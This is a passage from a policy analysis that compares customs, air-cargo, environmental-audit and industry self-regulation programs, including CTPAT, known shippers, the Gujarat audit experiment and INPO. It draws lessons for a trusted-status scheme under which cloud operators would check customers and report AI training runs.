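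The ordinary seizure figures can't settle the matter because CBP inspects its members less, and so learns less about them. CBP says that all shipments remain subject to random inspection, and the results of those inspections alone would give a much fairer comparison. In the compliance formula, lighter inspection raises *V*, the value of the status, but lowers *p*, the chance of being caught and punished.

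Trusted-operator status for compute providers would have this problem if its reward were fewer audits, because officials would record few violations at operators they rarely visited. Faster chip delivery is a safer reward since it doesn't reduce inspections.

### Smuggling through members

GAO's report describes incidents in which a CTPAT trucking company carried marijuana along the Canadian border, a member railroad's train brought two people illegally across the Mexican border, and an air carrier brought khat, a stimulant plant that is illegal in the United States, into a large American airport. Most of the suspensions and removals for which CBP recorded details involved drug smuggling, and most concerned incidents at the southwest border.

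Drug traffickers have reason to want a certified trader's truck because it can use the fast lane and officers are less likely to open it. They don't need the company's cooperation, since bribing one driver or warehouse worker may be enough. A barred customer would similarly want access to an approved data center, where officials might ask fewer questions about who was using the chips.

When CBP began revalidating members in 2007, it started with Mexican long-distance trucking companies and visited them every year because the risk of drug trafficking was high. Other members could expect a visit every three years. The yearly visits were a sensible exception to lighter checks for members, since a company's good paperwork doesn't make its route any safer.

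Trucking companies on the Mexican border also seem to have been allowed fewer incidents than airlines before being removed. The log lists 58 of these truckers with 66 incidents, little more than one each, and 31 air carriers with 888, or about 29 each. Airlines carry far more consignments, which probably explains much of the difference. But the figures would also fit a practice of removing small truckers after one drug seizure while letting airlines stay after about 30. GAO doesn't break down suspensions by type of company, so it isn't possible to tell whether this happened.

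### Compulsory validation for some foreign importers

From January 5, 2027, a foreign company can act as its own importer only if CBP has validated it under CTPAT, not just certified it on paper, according to Newsroom America's *CBP to Require CTPAT Validation for Foreign Importers of Record* (2026). Otherwise it must use a customs broker that CBP has validated.

A company counts as American if US citizens or permanent residents own at least 51% of it, or if it directly owns significant, debt-free real estate in the United States. Brokers must check this in corporate charters and financial statements, and keep the records for five years. The rule defines beneficial owners much as American banking rules do, in order to expose shell companies. CBP is also revising its guidelines so that it can pursue brokers under a second law, in addition to imposing the existing penalties, which have been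 capped at $30,000.

This resembles the customer checks that a trusted compute provider would have to make. Like BIS's chip rule of the same month, it also treats companies differently by nationality. But a foreign importer can earn equal treatment through its own conduct, unlike the Malaysian data center company in Johor.

The rule makes CTPAT status far more valuable, less than a year after GAO reported that CBP rarely investigated members' incidents. It will probably also bring more applications for the same specialists to handle. Freight forwarders have asked for a delay until July 2027 because they fear higher costs and disruption, according to STAT Times' *AfA urges CBP to delay new foreign importer rules* (2026). Expeditors' *CBP Requests Comments on CTPAT and Foreign Export Documentation Expansion* (2026) reports that CBP has meanwhile asked the public for ideas on expanding CTPAT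 and its benefits.

### The EU's authorised economic operators

The European Union has run a similar scheme since 2008. National customs agencies approve "authorised economic operators" (AEOs), and every other member state must recognise the approval. The number of authorisations grew from 512 in the first year to 18,210 in 2022, according to the European Court of Auditors' audit of the scheme (*Ovlašteni gospodarski subjekti*, 2023, Croatian edition). AEOs were involved in 74% of EU imports and 83% of exports in 2020.

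In the EU, a trader can apply for simpler customs procedures, lighter security checks, or both. It must have a good record on customs and tax, keep proper accounts and be solvent. For lighter security checks, it must also meet requirements for protecting its premises and cargo. Customs officials assess the trader before granting the status, so the EU has no equivalent of CTPAT's Tier 1, in which benefits begin before a visit. The benefits include fewer checks and advance notice when customs decides to check a shipment. EU rules allow customs to withhold that notice when it might spoil the check, since a smuggler could use the warning to hide evidence.

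The European Court of Auditors examined the AEO scheme in Bulgaria, Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain from 2019 to 2022 and surveyed AEOs across the EU. It concluded that the scheme helps trade and improves security, and that the states had sound procedures for approving traders but monitored them less consistently afterwards. The EU also had no adequate way to measure the scheme's results. The auditors write that AEOs commit far fewer infringements, but AEOs also undergo fewer controls, so this evidence has the same weakness as the 1% figure for CTPAT.

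European customs agencies can suspend an AEO while they look into a possible breach and revoke its status if it no longer meets the conditions. A trader that loses the status generally can't apply again for three years, which is a much heavier penalty than the air carrier's six-month suspension from CTPAT. But the rules depend on whether a trader has committed serious or repeated infringements, and the European Court of Auditors found that EU law did not define these clearly. Member states interpreted this criterion differently, so a trader could lose its status in one country for something that another would overlook.

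The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a new customs code acknowledged the problem, citing "divergent national practices" and difficulties in monitoring whether AEOs comply, according to the text reproduced in a draft European Parliament report. It included a new "Trust and Check" status, which customs authorities should suspend if a trader commits fraud or a serious infringement, according to Parltrack's *Establishing the Union Customs Code and the European Union Customs Authority*. This wording makes it harder for an agency to ignore a bad case, but someone still has to decide which infringements are serious.

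Both schemes also give benefits to traders that other governments have approved. CTPAT has 19 arrangements for this, covering 45 countries, including all EU members. By the end of 2022, the EU had signed agreements with nine countries, including the United States, Japan and China. The European Court of Auditors found that member states rarely recognized the status of foreign AEOs and that the Commission did not systematically monitor how the agreements worked.

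Mutual recognition spares traders a second inspection, but it makes one country's customs agency rely on another's. Under its agreement with China, the EU accepts Chinese officials' findings about sites that CBP staff could not enter in 2008. Governments that recognized each other's trusted data centers would also have to decide whether to rely on each other's inspectors. BIS could rely on Malaysian inspectors to check the customer files of a company in Johor, which might be better than no check at all. But it would first need to know how often those inspectors visit and what they do when they find a breach.

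## Known shippers: lighter screening of air cargo

Under the known-shipper program, the American government relies on airlines and freight forwarders (companies that collect goods from many senders and book space on planes) to vet and vouch for their established customers. For years, most of those customers' cargo could fly on passenger planes without anyone opening or X-raying it. Cloud operators that checked their own customers for a government would be in much the same position as the forwarders.

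### How a shipper becomes known

The program began before the September 11 attacks, when forwarders could also send unknown shippers' cargo on passenger planes if someone screened it. After the attacks, the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) banned that cargo from passenger planes altogether.

Congress had also ordered TSA to ensure that everything carried on passenger planes was screened. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005) explains that TSA met this duty for cargo mainly by counting known-shipper status as screening. TSA's chief counsel had advised that screening could include ways of evaluating cargo other than inspection. From November 2003, airlines also had to inspect a randomly selected share of cargo. TSA kept the percentage secret and exempted some kinds of goods. GAO's staff saw a considerable amount of exempt cargo at the four airports where they watched loading.

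TSA estimated in 2002 that physically inspecting all cargo on passenger planes would cost up to $3.61 billion over ten years, and it also feared long delays. Trusting regular customers was much cheaper, and it let passenger airlines keep a cargo business that brought in about $17 billion in 2004.

There were about 1.5 million known shippers in 2005, along with 3,800 forwarders and 285 airlines. About 80% of shippers used a forwarder. TSA regulated the airlines and forwarders but not the shippers, so the company that vetted a shipper was usually one that wanted its business.

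TSA keeps the exact vetting rules secret, but its *Air Cargo Security Requirements* (2024) shows what information it now collects. An airline or forwarder enters the shipper's name, address and phone number into the Known Shipper Management System, which TSA expects to take two minutes. Companies make about 800,000 entries a year. TSA pays an outside service $6.5 million a year to vet the businesses, or roughly $8 an entry.

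If the system can't take a shipper's details, someone from the airline or forwarder visits the business and fills in a form that both sides sign. TSA expects about 1,400 of these manual cases a year, fewer than one in 500. An $8 check may well expose an invented company, but it is much less likely to reveal that a real company has a dangerous employee or that someone else is using its name.

### Problems with the database and the checks

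Until 2004, each airline and forwarder kept its own list of known shippers, so a shipper had to qualify again with each new airline or forwarder it used. In February 2004, TSA opened a central database. A forwarder could look up an unfamiliar company and accept its cargo immediately if another forwarder or an airline had already vouched for it. The system also compared names with a list of restricted entities.

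Joining was voluntary, and by May 2005 the database held about 400,000 shippers, less than a third of TSA's estimated total. GAO found that these records might be unreliable and warned that the eligibility rules might not stop terrorists from becoming known shippers.

TSA's inspectors found violations in over 40% of their visits to forwarders between January 2003 and January 2005, compared with less than 10% of their visits to airlines. Yet they had visited fewer than half of the forwarders' 10,000 facilities since late 2001. TSA did many more inspections in 2004, partly by checking fewer things on each visit.

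Few violations led to a fine. Of the 4,343 that inspectors found, they settled almost 60% with advice and training on the spot. TSA recommended civil penalties in 185 cases and had issued 11, with 159 still pending. Even if it eventually collected the $25,000 maximum for an airline in all 185 cases, the average fine would be

$$\frac{185 \times 25{,}000}{4{,}343} \approx \$1{,}065$$

for each violation that TSA had already discovered. A forwarder could easily lose more than that by turning away one regular customer.

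Two years later, the Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General's *Transportation Security Administration's Oversight of Passenger Aircraft Cargo Security Faces Significant Challenges* (2007) found that TSA inspectors rarely watched anyone accept or screen cargo. They usually compared shipping documents with the airline's screening log. When the auditors visited 40 cargo facilities at five large airports, they found shipments whose papers recorded a screening that had never happened, which an inspector checking only the papers would have missed.

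The inspector general then audited the known-shipper program itself. According to the audit's summary (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2009), TSA's guidance on judging shippers was so unclear that companies could interpret it differently and might wrongly classify shippers as known. Neither the manual procedures nor the 2004 database gave adequate assurance that only known shippers' cargo went on passenger planes. TSA also couldn't tell from its inspections and tests whether airlines and forwarders were following the rules.

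TSA had introduced a replacement database in January 2007 and planned to make it the only electronic way to verify shippers starting that April. FCW's *IG* (2009), a trade press report on the audit, says that TSA postponed this to October and then indefinitely, and had spent more than $34 million on the database by July 2008. A contractor blamed the underlying software, which couldn't handle so many records. TSA accepted five of the audit's six recommendations, and the database is now its main method of recording known shippers.

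### The 2007 screening law

By the 2009 audit, Congress had stopped relying on the sender's reputation. A 2007 law that carried out recommendations of the 9/11 Commission required physical screening of half the cargo on passenger planes by February 2009 and all of it by August 2010. The screening had to provide as much security as the screening of checked baggage. The law also barred TSA from counting a check of the known-shipper database alone as screening.

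The known-shipper program continued, but known shippers no longer get lighter inspection. A sender still generally has to be known before its goods can go on a passenger plane, and the goods now have to go through screening as well. In the compliance formula, *V*, the value of the status, now comes from access to passenger flights. That is an improvement, because a smuggler gains less by becoming a known shipper.

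TSA raised the required share from 50% in February 2009 to 75% in May 2010. It met the August deadline for flights from American airports, but not until December 2012 did it meet the requirement for passenger flights arriving from abroad. The law left out planes that carry only cargo, though an international standard has since narrowed that gap. TSA's *Certified Cargo Screening Standard Security Program* explains that from mid-2021 countries had to apply security controls, including screening where practicable, to all cargo on international commercial flights.

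### Letting companies screen their own cargo

Airlines couldn't have screened everything at the airport without long delays, so in 2009 TSA created the Certified Cargo Screening Program. It lets manufacturers, forwarders and independent companies screen cargo at their own sites and deliver it ready to load.

A company applies at least 90 days before it wants to start screening. TSA assesses the building and checks the backgrounds of the people who will screen or handle cargo. The company may use only methods that TSA has approved, such as X-ray machines, explosive trace detectors, dogs or hand searches. After screening a shipment, it has to guard the goods until an airline takes them, so that no one can add a bomb. The certificate lasts 36 months, and the company then has to apply again.

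Recruitment was slow at first. According to Defense Daily's *TSA Sees Jump in Manufacturers Joining Air Cargo Screening Program*, TSA had certified 686 locations by mid-May 2010, just over 200 of them belonging to shippers. GAO reported the next month that fewer shippers had joined than TSA wanted, and that TSA had not studied how many inspectors the program would need. By December 2011 the program had more than 1,215 certified facilities, according to TSA's *2011 Department Accomplishments and Day in the Life* (2011), and forwarders accounted for over half of the screened cargo.

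The number had fallen to 714 by February 2020, when John Beckius, head of TSA's air cargo division, testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *Promoting Safe Skies through Scanning and Screening* (2020), he said TSA had carried out 1,810 inspections of certified facilities in fiscal year 2019, or about two and a half per facility. Inspectors found 379 violations, 63 of them in high-risk areas such as how a facility accepted and screened cargo.

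Since one inspection can produce several findings, at most 21% of inspections found a violation, about half the rate at forwarders in 2003–2005. The comparison is rough because inspectors may have checked different things and can still correct some problems on the spot. But it suggests that companies behave better when they have a defined job and an inspector visits regularly.

A 2019 TSA review found that certified facilities had sometimes screened cargo badly or not at all. It also found that their screeners went through weaker background checks than airline screeners did. TSA was considering criminal-record checks for all the facilities' employees.

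TSA has since extended the idea to private companies with explosive-detection dogs. Before a dog and its handler can screen cargo, a private examiner approved by TSA has to test whether they can find explosives. Congress barred TSA from spending federal money on this certification, so the companies presumably pay the examiners. That would give the examiners some reason to be lenient, though it is harder for them to excuse a dog that misses a hidden sample than a vague security plan.

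### The printer bombs of October 2010

Less than three months after the screening deadline, terrorists in Yemen sent two bombs to the United States inside printers. They packed the explosive into the toner cartridges and addressed the parcels to synagogues in Chicago. The woman who left the parcels at courier offices in Sanaa used a student's identity. Yemeni police arrested the student and then released them.

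The bombs got as far as Dubai and East Midlands Airport in England. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Enhanced Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)* (2025), they had been on several flights when intelligence agencies found them. At least one had reportedly flown on passenger planes. Even with tracking numbers from Saudi intelligence, the British officers who first searched the East Midlands parcel missed the bomb.

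The new American screening law didn't cover these parcels, because their last flights to the United States would have been on cargo planes and their passenger flights were between other countries. But the attack exposed weaknesses in both checking senders and inspecting parcels. The name and address given to the couriers belonged to a real person, so looking up the sender would not have raised much suspicion. Physical inspection also failed, because the bomb-makers had designed the devices to look like ordinary printers on an X-ray.

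American customs officers had little chance to intervene because airlines did not have to send them cargo details until four hours before landing, or until takeoff on shorter flights. By then, a suspicious parcel could already be in the air. In December 2010, CBP and TSA began a voluntary trial in which carriers sent the details before loading. Officials could then ask for more information, order extra screening, or forbid the carrier to load the parcel. CBP made participation compulsory in June 2018, more than seven years after the attack.

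The United States also banned cargo from Yemen. The European Union began regulating airlines that bring in cargo from other countries, and since 2014 most of these airlines have needed an independent validator to examine their security at the foreign airport.

### The incendiary parcels of July 2024

In July 2024, parcels sent from Lithuania caught fire at courier sites in Leipzig and Birmingham and on a truck in Poland. Lithuanian prosecutors have linked the plot to Russian military intelligence. The Leipzig parcel ignited shortly before it was due to be loaded onto a cargo plane. CBP writes that such a fire in the air could have destroyed an aircraft.

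Officials have published little about which checks the parcels passed. EU rules require a courier to have a parcel from an ordinary member of the public screened before it flies. Either screening missed the devices, or the parcels caught fire before anyone had screened them. The devices reportedly contained magnesium, which burns fiercely but isn't an explosive, so dogs and trace detectors meant to find explosives might not have reacted to it.

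CBP started working with carriers on new data requirements the next month and made them law in November 2025. Carriers must now give the recipient's email address and phone number, and say where the sender packed the parcel or where the courier will collect it. They must also report whether the sender is a "verified known consignor".

If it isn't, CBP may require details of the sender's account, including when the customer opened it, how often they ship, how they pay and the IP address of the device used to create the account. An account opened yesterday from an unexpected country would deserve a closer look. A cloud operator already has most of these facts about its own customers.

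CBP has thus restored a benefit for known senders, though a smaller one than the original program offered. A verified sender may have to answer fewer questions, but officials can still order an inspection or keep the parcel off the plane.

### Known consignors in the EU

The European Union kept the original benefit but made the status harder to get. Cargo from a "known consignor" can normally fly without screening, even on a passenger plane. European forwarders could once recognize known consignors themselves, based on a signed declaration. Rules that took effect in 2010 gave that decision to national aviation authorities, and existing known consignors had until 2013 to requalify.

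An official from the authority, or an independent validator it has approved, visits the site with a detailed checklist. The visitor looks at who can enter the packing area, how the company recruits and trains the staff who work there, and how it protects goods until a forwarder or airline collects them. The approval covers only that site, and the company needs another visit at least every five years. Forwarders check an EU database before accepting the cargo as secure.

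Forwarders could still approve a lesser category, "account consignors", whose goods could fly only on planes without passengers, until the EU ended that category in 2021. In 2007 GAO suggested that the United States could strengthen its air cargo security by using foreign governments' practices, though it expected some to be hard to adopt.

| Status | Who grants it | What they check | What happens to the cargo |
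|---|---|---|---|
| Known shipper, before the 2007 law | Airline or forwarder | Whether the customer is an established business | Most flew on passenger planes without inspection |
| Known shipper, now | Airline or forwarder, through TSA's system | Mostly name, address and phone number | Someone still has to screen it |
| Certified screening facility | TSA | The building, staff, equipment and procedures | The facility screens it and guards it until handover |
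| EU known consignor | National aviation authority | How the site packs and protects its goods | It normally flies without screening |

Under the EU's approach, secure packing can prevent some attacks that an X-ray would miss. But five years is a long time between compulsory visits, and a corrupt packer at an approved site can send something that nobody else will examine. The American approach costs more per shipment but depends less on the sender's staff.

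### Trusting a party or certifying a task

An airline that vouches for a shipper is predicting that everything the shipper sends will be safe. TSA can't easily test that prediction, since it may hold for years and then fail once. A certified screening facility's promise is easier to test because the facility only promises to examine each box in a particular way, and an inspector can hide a dummy bomb in a box to see whether the staff find it.

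A cloud operator could promise the government that a customer is trustworthy, or it could promise to verify the customer's owners, measure the customer's computing power and ask about any use that doesn't match the customer's stated purpose. The operator is in a poor position to make the first promise because it doesn't control what the customer will do next year, but the government can reasonably hold it to the second.

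Officials could test the second promise too. They could apply for a large cluster through a shell company and see what the operator asked for. *Global Shell Games* reports a similar test, in which researchers posed as clients. Officials could also rent chips under the claim that they would serve a finished model, then start training a new one. They could then directly estimate how often an operator misses a false customer, which would be more useful than a count of completed forms.

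The case for trusting established customers is also weaker in AI than in air cargo. A manufacturer that has shipped machine parts for twenty years has no reason to blow up a plane, so an airline can learn something useful from its history. The companies most likely to train a dangerous model include the best-known AI developers, and operators can infer very little about what those companies' next models will be able to do from a long record of paid cloud bills. If operators exempted known customers from monitoring, they would stop watching many of the largest training runs.

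Sharing approvals between operators, as TSA's database does between forwarders, would create another risk. Suppose each operator wrongly accepts a false customer with probability *q*, and the customer can try *n* operators that decide independently. The chance that at least one accepts it is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If *q* is 10%, a customer that tries ten operators has a 65% chance of fooling at least one. Without a shared list, it can use only the operators it fooled. If all ten honor one another's approvals, approval by the most careless operator also gives the customer access to the other nine. Operators would therefore need to share their refusals as well, and each would still have to check how the customer uses that operator's machines.

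Cargo screeners know roughly what a bomb looks like, although the attacks of 2010 and 2024 show how attackers adapt. The comparison with compute is limited because a cloud operator can measure a training run but has no equivalent way to recognize a dangerous one.

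## How the programs compare on gaming, capture and enforcement

TSA's known-shipper check only has to establish that a business is genuine, and CBP's customs validation looks at such things as how a company seals its containers. These are easier to judge than whether a training run is dangerous, yet both agencies struggled with them for years. Some of the trouble came from gaming, in which a company gets or keeps a status without doing what it certifies. Some came from capture, in which overseers end up serving the companies they oversee, and some from agencies' reluctance to revoke a status. The table compares the four programs on the features relevant to these problems, using the 2024 terms for the Data Center VEU.

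| | Data Center VEU | FedRAMP | CTPAT | Known shipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the status covers | An operator's approved data centers | One cloud service, within a boundary its provider draws | A trader's security procedures | A sender's standing as a genuine business |
| Who assesses | Officials from four departments | A firm the provider chooses, then an agency and FedRAMP | CBP specialists | An airline or forwarder, using TSA's database |
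| Who pays | Government, though the rules don't mention the cost of site visits | The provider | Government | TSA for the database check, the airline or forwarder for any visit |
| What the benefit is worth | Chips without a licence for each shipment | Federal customers, though agencies also buy unapproved services | Fewer examinations, with no published value in money | Once, flying without inspection; now, access to passenger planes |
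| How breaches come to light | Operators' own reports and reviews of their records | Yearly tests, providers' own data, insiders and journalists | Mostly seizures of cargo | Inspections of airlines and forwarders |
| How often holders lose it | No known holders; six of eleven in the older VEU program within 13 months | Unknown | About 136 to 166 of the 480 members involved in incidents over five years | Unknown |

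A company deciding whether to cheat would want the figures in the bottom row, and for two of the programs it couldn't find them.

### Status for documents or for conduct

All four programs start from a company's written description of itself, but they differ in how soon anyone checks it against the company's behavior. FedRAMP does best here because an assessor tests the service before approval. CTPAT gives its lowest tier some benefit before CBP has visited, and a known shipper may never receive a visit. In the data center program, the review committee could require a site visit before approval but didn't have to.

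A company can game a document by writing something false or by leaving something out. Prosecutors allege that the former Accenture manager did the first, while Microsoft's security plans did not mention engineers in China. Penalties for false statements work much better against lies than against omissions, since a company can always argue that nobody asked. The 2024 data center rules partly addressed this by treating whatever an operator wrote in its application as a continuing representation, according to the Federal Register notice. An operator that let its security decline and kept quiet would therefore be in breach. This gives officials grounds to act once they know about the decline, but it doesn't help them detect it.

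A status is harder to game when it certifies a task that an inspector can watch or repeat. This may help explain why certified cargo screening facilities had a better inspection record than forwarders. Likewise, a government would do better to certify operators for measuring how much computing power their customers use than for having a policy on measuring it.

### Paid assessors or indispensable members

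Capture at FedRAMP came both from providers choosing and paying their assessors and from the government's dependence on a few very large providers. With Microsoft's GCC High, the dependence did more harm. A more independent assessor would have given FedRAMP a franker report, but FedRAMP already knew enough to refuse approval. It approved the product because agencies were using it.

CTPAT also suggests that removing the payment isn't enough. CBP's specialists work for the government, and traders can't pick a lenient one, but CBP still reinstated an air carrier after dozens of incidents and let it continue through dozens more. CBP has one member of staff for every 70 companies, which probably explains more of this than any conflict of interest.

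But harm from paid assessors is also harder to see. A lenient report looks the same as a report on a company with nothing wrong, and most FedRAMP applications don't get the 480 hours of official review that GCC High did. To measure how much payment distorts reports, somebody has to repeat the assessor's work, as economists did for pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

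Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Even so, plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit that would have cost around $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

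Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
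2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the repeat readings got about $1,050 per audit, and the worst quarter got $700.

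The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also took readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust from their boilers, but the repeat readings showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

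The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from the more honest firms volunteering for the experiment.

Average pollution also fell at plants under the new rules, and about six months after the last audits it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close the plant or had its utilities cut off in over 70% of its actions against readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against readings less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit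 therefore had little reason to cut pollution, even once their auditors reported honestly.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered on its own, but that comparison wasn't randomized. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in the first year, and better auditing doesn't help when a plant files nothing. Two years may also be too short for plants and auditors to learn how to corrupt the people doing the repeat visits. The extra cost was modest, at around $1,300 a plant.

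The most worrying finding for FedRAMP is that nearly a third of readings in Gujarat were false under the old system, even though it had certification, rotation and a severe penalty for lying. FedRAMP's accreditation is the same general kind of safeguard. Cloud assessors may well be more honest than Gujarat's auditors, since a few well-known firms have more reputation to lose, but nobody has repeated a random sample of their tests to find out. Duflo and colleagues note that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have failed to keep reports reliable without oversight.

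The bunching of figures just below the limit also suggests a simple check on training reports. If many developers declared runs of 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and almost none declared 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, a regulator should be suspicious. Some developers would really have kept their runs under the threshold, so the regulator would need operators' records to identify false reports.

### Responsible Care

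The regulator in Gujarat could close a plant, but in the program King and Lenox studied in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, members faced no real threat of punishment in practice. The American chemical industry's trade association started the program, Responsible Care, in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required them to reduce waste, for example, but set no targets. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, its chief executive signed the result, and no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a member for persistent failure but had never done so.

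King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that joined were already dirtier than their peers. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests more slowly. The slower improvement disappeared when the researchers compared each company only with its own past, so the safer conclusion is that membership made no measurable difference.

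Companies chose whether to join, so this isn't an experiment. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier, and the program may have prevented accidents that emissions data don't capture. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members were improving too, but no faster than nonmembers.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding as obstacles to such programs. Adverse selection corresponds to the condition for joining set out at the start, because bad performers join to hide their poor performance. Moral hazard corresponds to the condition for complying, because members neglect their obligations when nobody checks. Free riders benefit from a shared reputation that other members built.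 King and Lenox add that membership can work as informal insurance, because a company can point to it after an accident as proof of care. A cloud operator with trusted status could do the same after a theft of model weights, and the government that granted the status would find it awkward to dispute the claim.

### A voluntary program with a better record

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit and grade members' plants. Joseph Rees, whose detailed study King and Lenox cite, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer over the following two decades. The evidence is weaker than for Responsible Care in one respect, because every nuclear utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the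 government tightened its own rules over the same period.

INPO differs from Responsible Care mainly in what happens to a member that ignores it. Twice, INPO gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then did its own inspection and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO also had few members, and regulation limited competition between them, so they had less to gain by cutting corners.

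Like INPO's members, cloud operators are few and large, but they compete fiercely, and no regulator can close a data center because its operator failed to report a training run. A self-policing group of operators would therefore have few members, like INPO, but its sanctions would be as weak as Responsible Care's.

### Why agencies rarely withdraw a status

The *p* in the compliance formula combines two chances that are worth separating:

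$$p = p_1 \times p_2$$

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the chance of detecting the breach and *p*<sub>2</sub> is the chance of punishing it once detected. Suppose that officials detect 90% of breaches but punish only 5% of those they detect. Then *p* is 4.5%, the same as if they detected 5% and punished 90%. The Gujarat experiment raised *p*<sub>1</sub> at every plant, and pollution fell only where *p*<sub>2</sub> was already high.

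FedRAMP's reviewers had a high *p*<sub>1</sub> with GCC High but almost no *p*<sub>2</sub>, because withdrawing the product would have hurt the agencies using it. CBP suspended or removed roughly a third of members involved in incidents, a fairly high *p*<sub>2</sub>, but it examines members' cargo less often, which lowers its *p*<sub>1</sub>. Agencies also hesitate to penalize members for more ordinary reasons. CBP had no written criteria for suspending a member, so each case meant an argument. A program's managers may see a growing membership as a success and an expulsion as proof that their vetting failed. Removing the status altogether is often too harsh for a minor breach, which tempts officials to do nothing.

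The older VEU program seems to contradict this, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed six of the program's eleven holders within 13 months. The last three included Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), according to BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025). BIS could remove them easily because no American agency relied on those plants.

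However, the threat of losing the status deters cheating only to the extent that cheating raises the risk of losing it, so frequent withdrawals aren't enough by themselves. If an honest operator has a 30% chance of losing the status and a cheat has a 35% chance, cheating adds only five percentage points of risk. An agency that expels companies for reasons of trade policy can therefore give them as little incentive to comply as one that never expels anyone.

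Withdrawal is more credible when the agency can do without the company, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could, and when written criteria tie the decision to conduct. It also helps if the agency can withdraw only part of the benefit. The data center rules allowed BIS to suspend a status "in part", so it could have stopped chips going to one badly run site without affecting the operator's other sites. According to BIS, the committee that decides on admissions also decides on removals. This keeps expertise in one place, but officials must admit they chose badly when they remove an operator.

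### Where the comparison with computing breaks down

A customs officer can open a suspicious container, but a cloud operator usually can't inspect a suspicious workload without breaking a promise to the customer, and confidential computing may make inspection impossible. Measurements are also harder to repeat. Gujarat's engineers could repeat a reading ten days later because the plant was still polluting. A finished training run leaves records but can't be measured again, so anyone who wants to check an operator's measurements has to repeat them during the run or trust records that the operator controls.

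In other respects, computing is easier to oversee. A parcel passes through an airport in hours, while a frontier training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks. Inspectors can count the chips and meter the electricity, and it is harder to conceal who runs a large data center than who sent a parcel.

The small number of operators also has mixed effects. A government could afford to keep inspectors permanently at the largest sites, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at reactors, whereas CBP could never do that for 11,000 traders. But it would learn very slowly whether its program worked. Suppose that twelve operators each have a 5% chance of a serious breach in any year. The chance that none of them has one is

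$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$$

so a year without a breach would be more likely than not, even under a mediocre program. Officials couldn't run an experiment like Gujarat's on twelve companies. Nor could outsiders repeat King and Lenox's study, which depended on a public record of every large plant's emissions. No such record exists for training runs. And each operator is important enough that withdrawing its status would disrupt many customers, including some in government.

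The biggest difference may be how much harm a single failure can do. CTPAT has continued through about 2,200 logged incidents in five years, and a customs program that stopped 95% of smuggling would be very successful. If a status prevented 95% of thefts of dangerous models' weights, the remaining 5% could include one that nobody could reverse. The compliance formula doesn't capture this because it compares an operator's savings with its own possible losses, and no operator can lose more than it is worth, however much harm it causes to others.

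Air cargo is the closest precedent, since one bomb can destroy a plane. Congress decided that trusting the sender wasn't enough and required screening of every shipment on passenger planes. Governments can't yet do the equivalent for training runs, because no test of a run in progress can reliably show whether the model will be dangerous. But any single missed run may pose little danger. Developers have completed many large runs without a disaster, and if that continues, a program that misses a few would be tolerable. Officials have to choose how much checking to require before they know how dangerous a missed run would be.

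## How the obligations could be attached to a fast lane

A voluntary status works only if it offers operators a benefit they want and the government can legally attach conditions to that benefit. American agencies can offer export approvals, public contracts, federal land, and faster permits and power connections. Export approvals have the firmest legal basis for conditions, but operators don't need them to build in the United States.

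| Benefit | Main US legal authority | Who values it most | Could safety conditions be attached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export approvals | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Foreign operators, and American ones building abroad | Yes, if they serve national security or foreign policy |
| Public contracts | Procurement law and the FedRAMP Authorization Act | Clouds that sell to agencies | Yes for the service the government buys; company-wide duties probably need Congress |
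| Federal land | Atomic Energy Act and the military leasing statute, among others | Builders of very large new sites | Yes, as lease terms |
| Faster federal permits | FAST-41, a 2015 law on permits for big projects, and environmental laws | Builders whose projects need federal permits | Perhaps as a test for priority treatment, but rarely in the permit itself |
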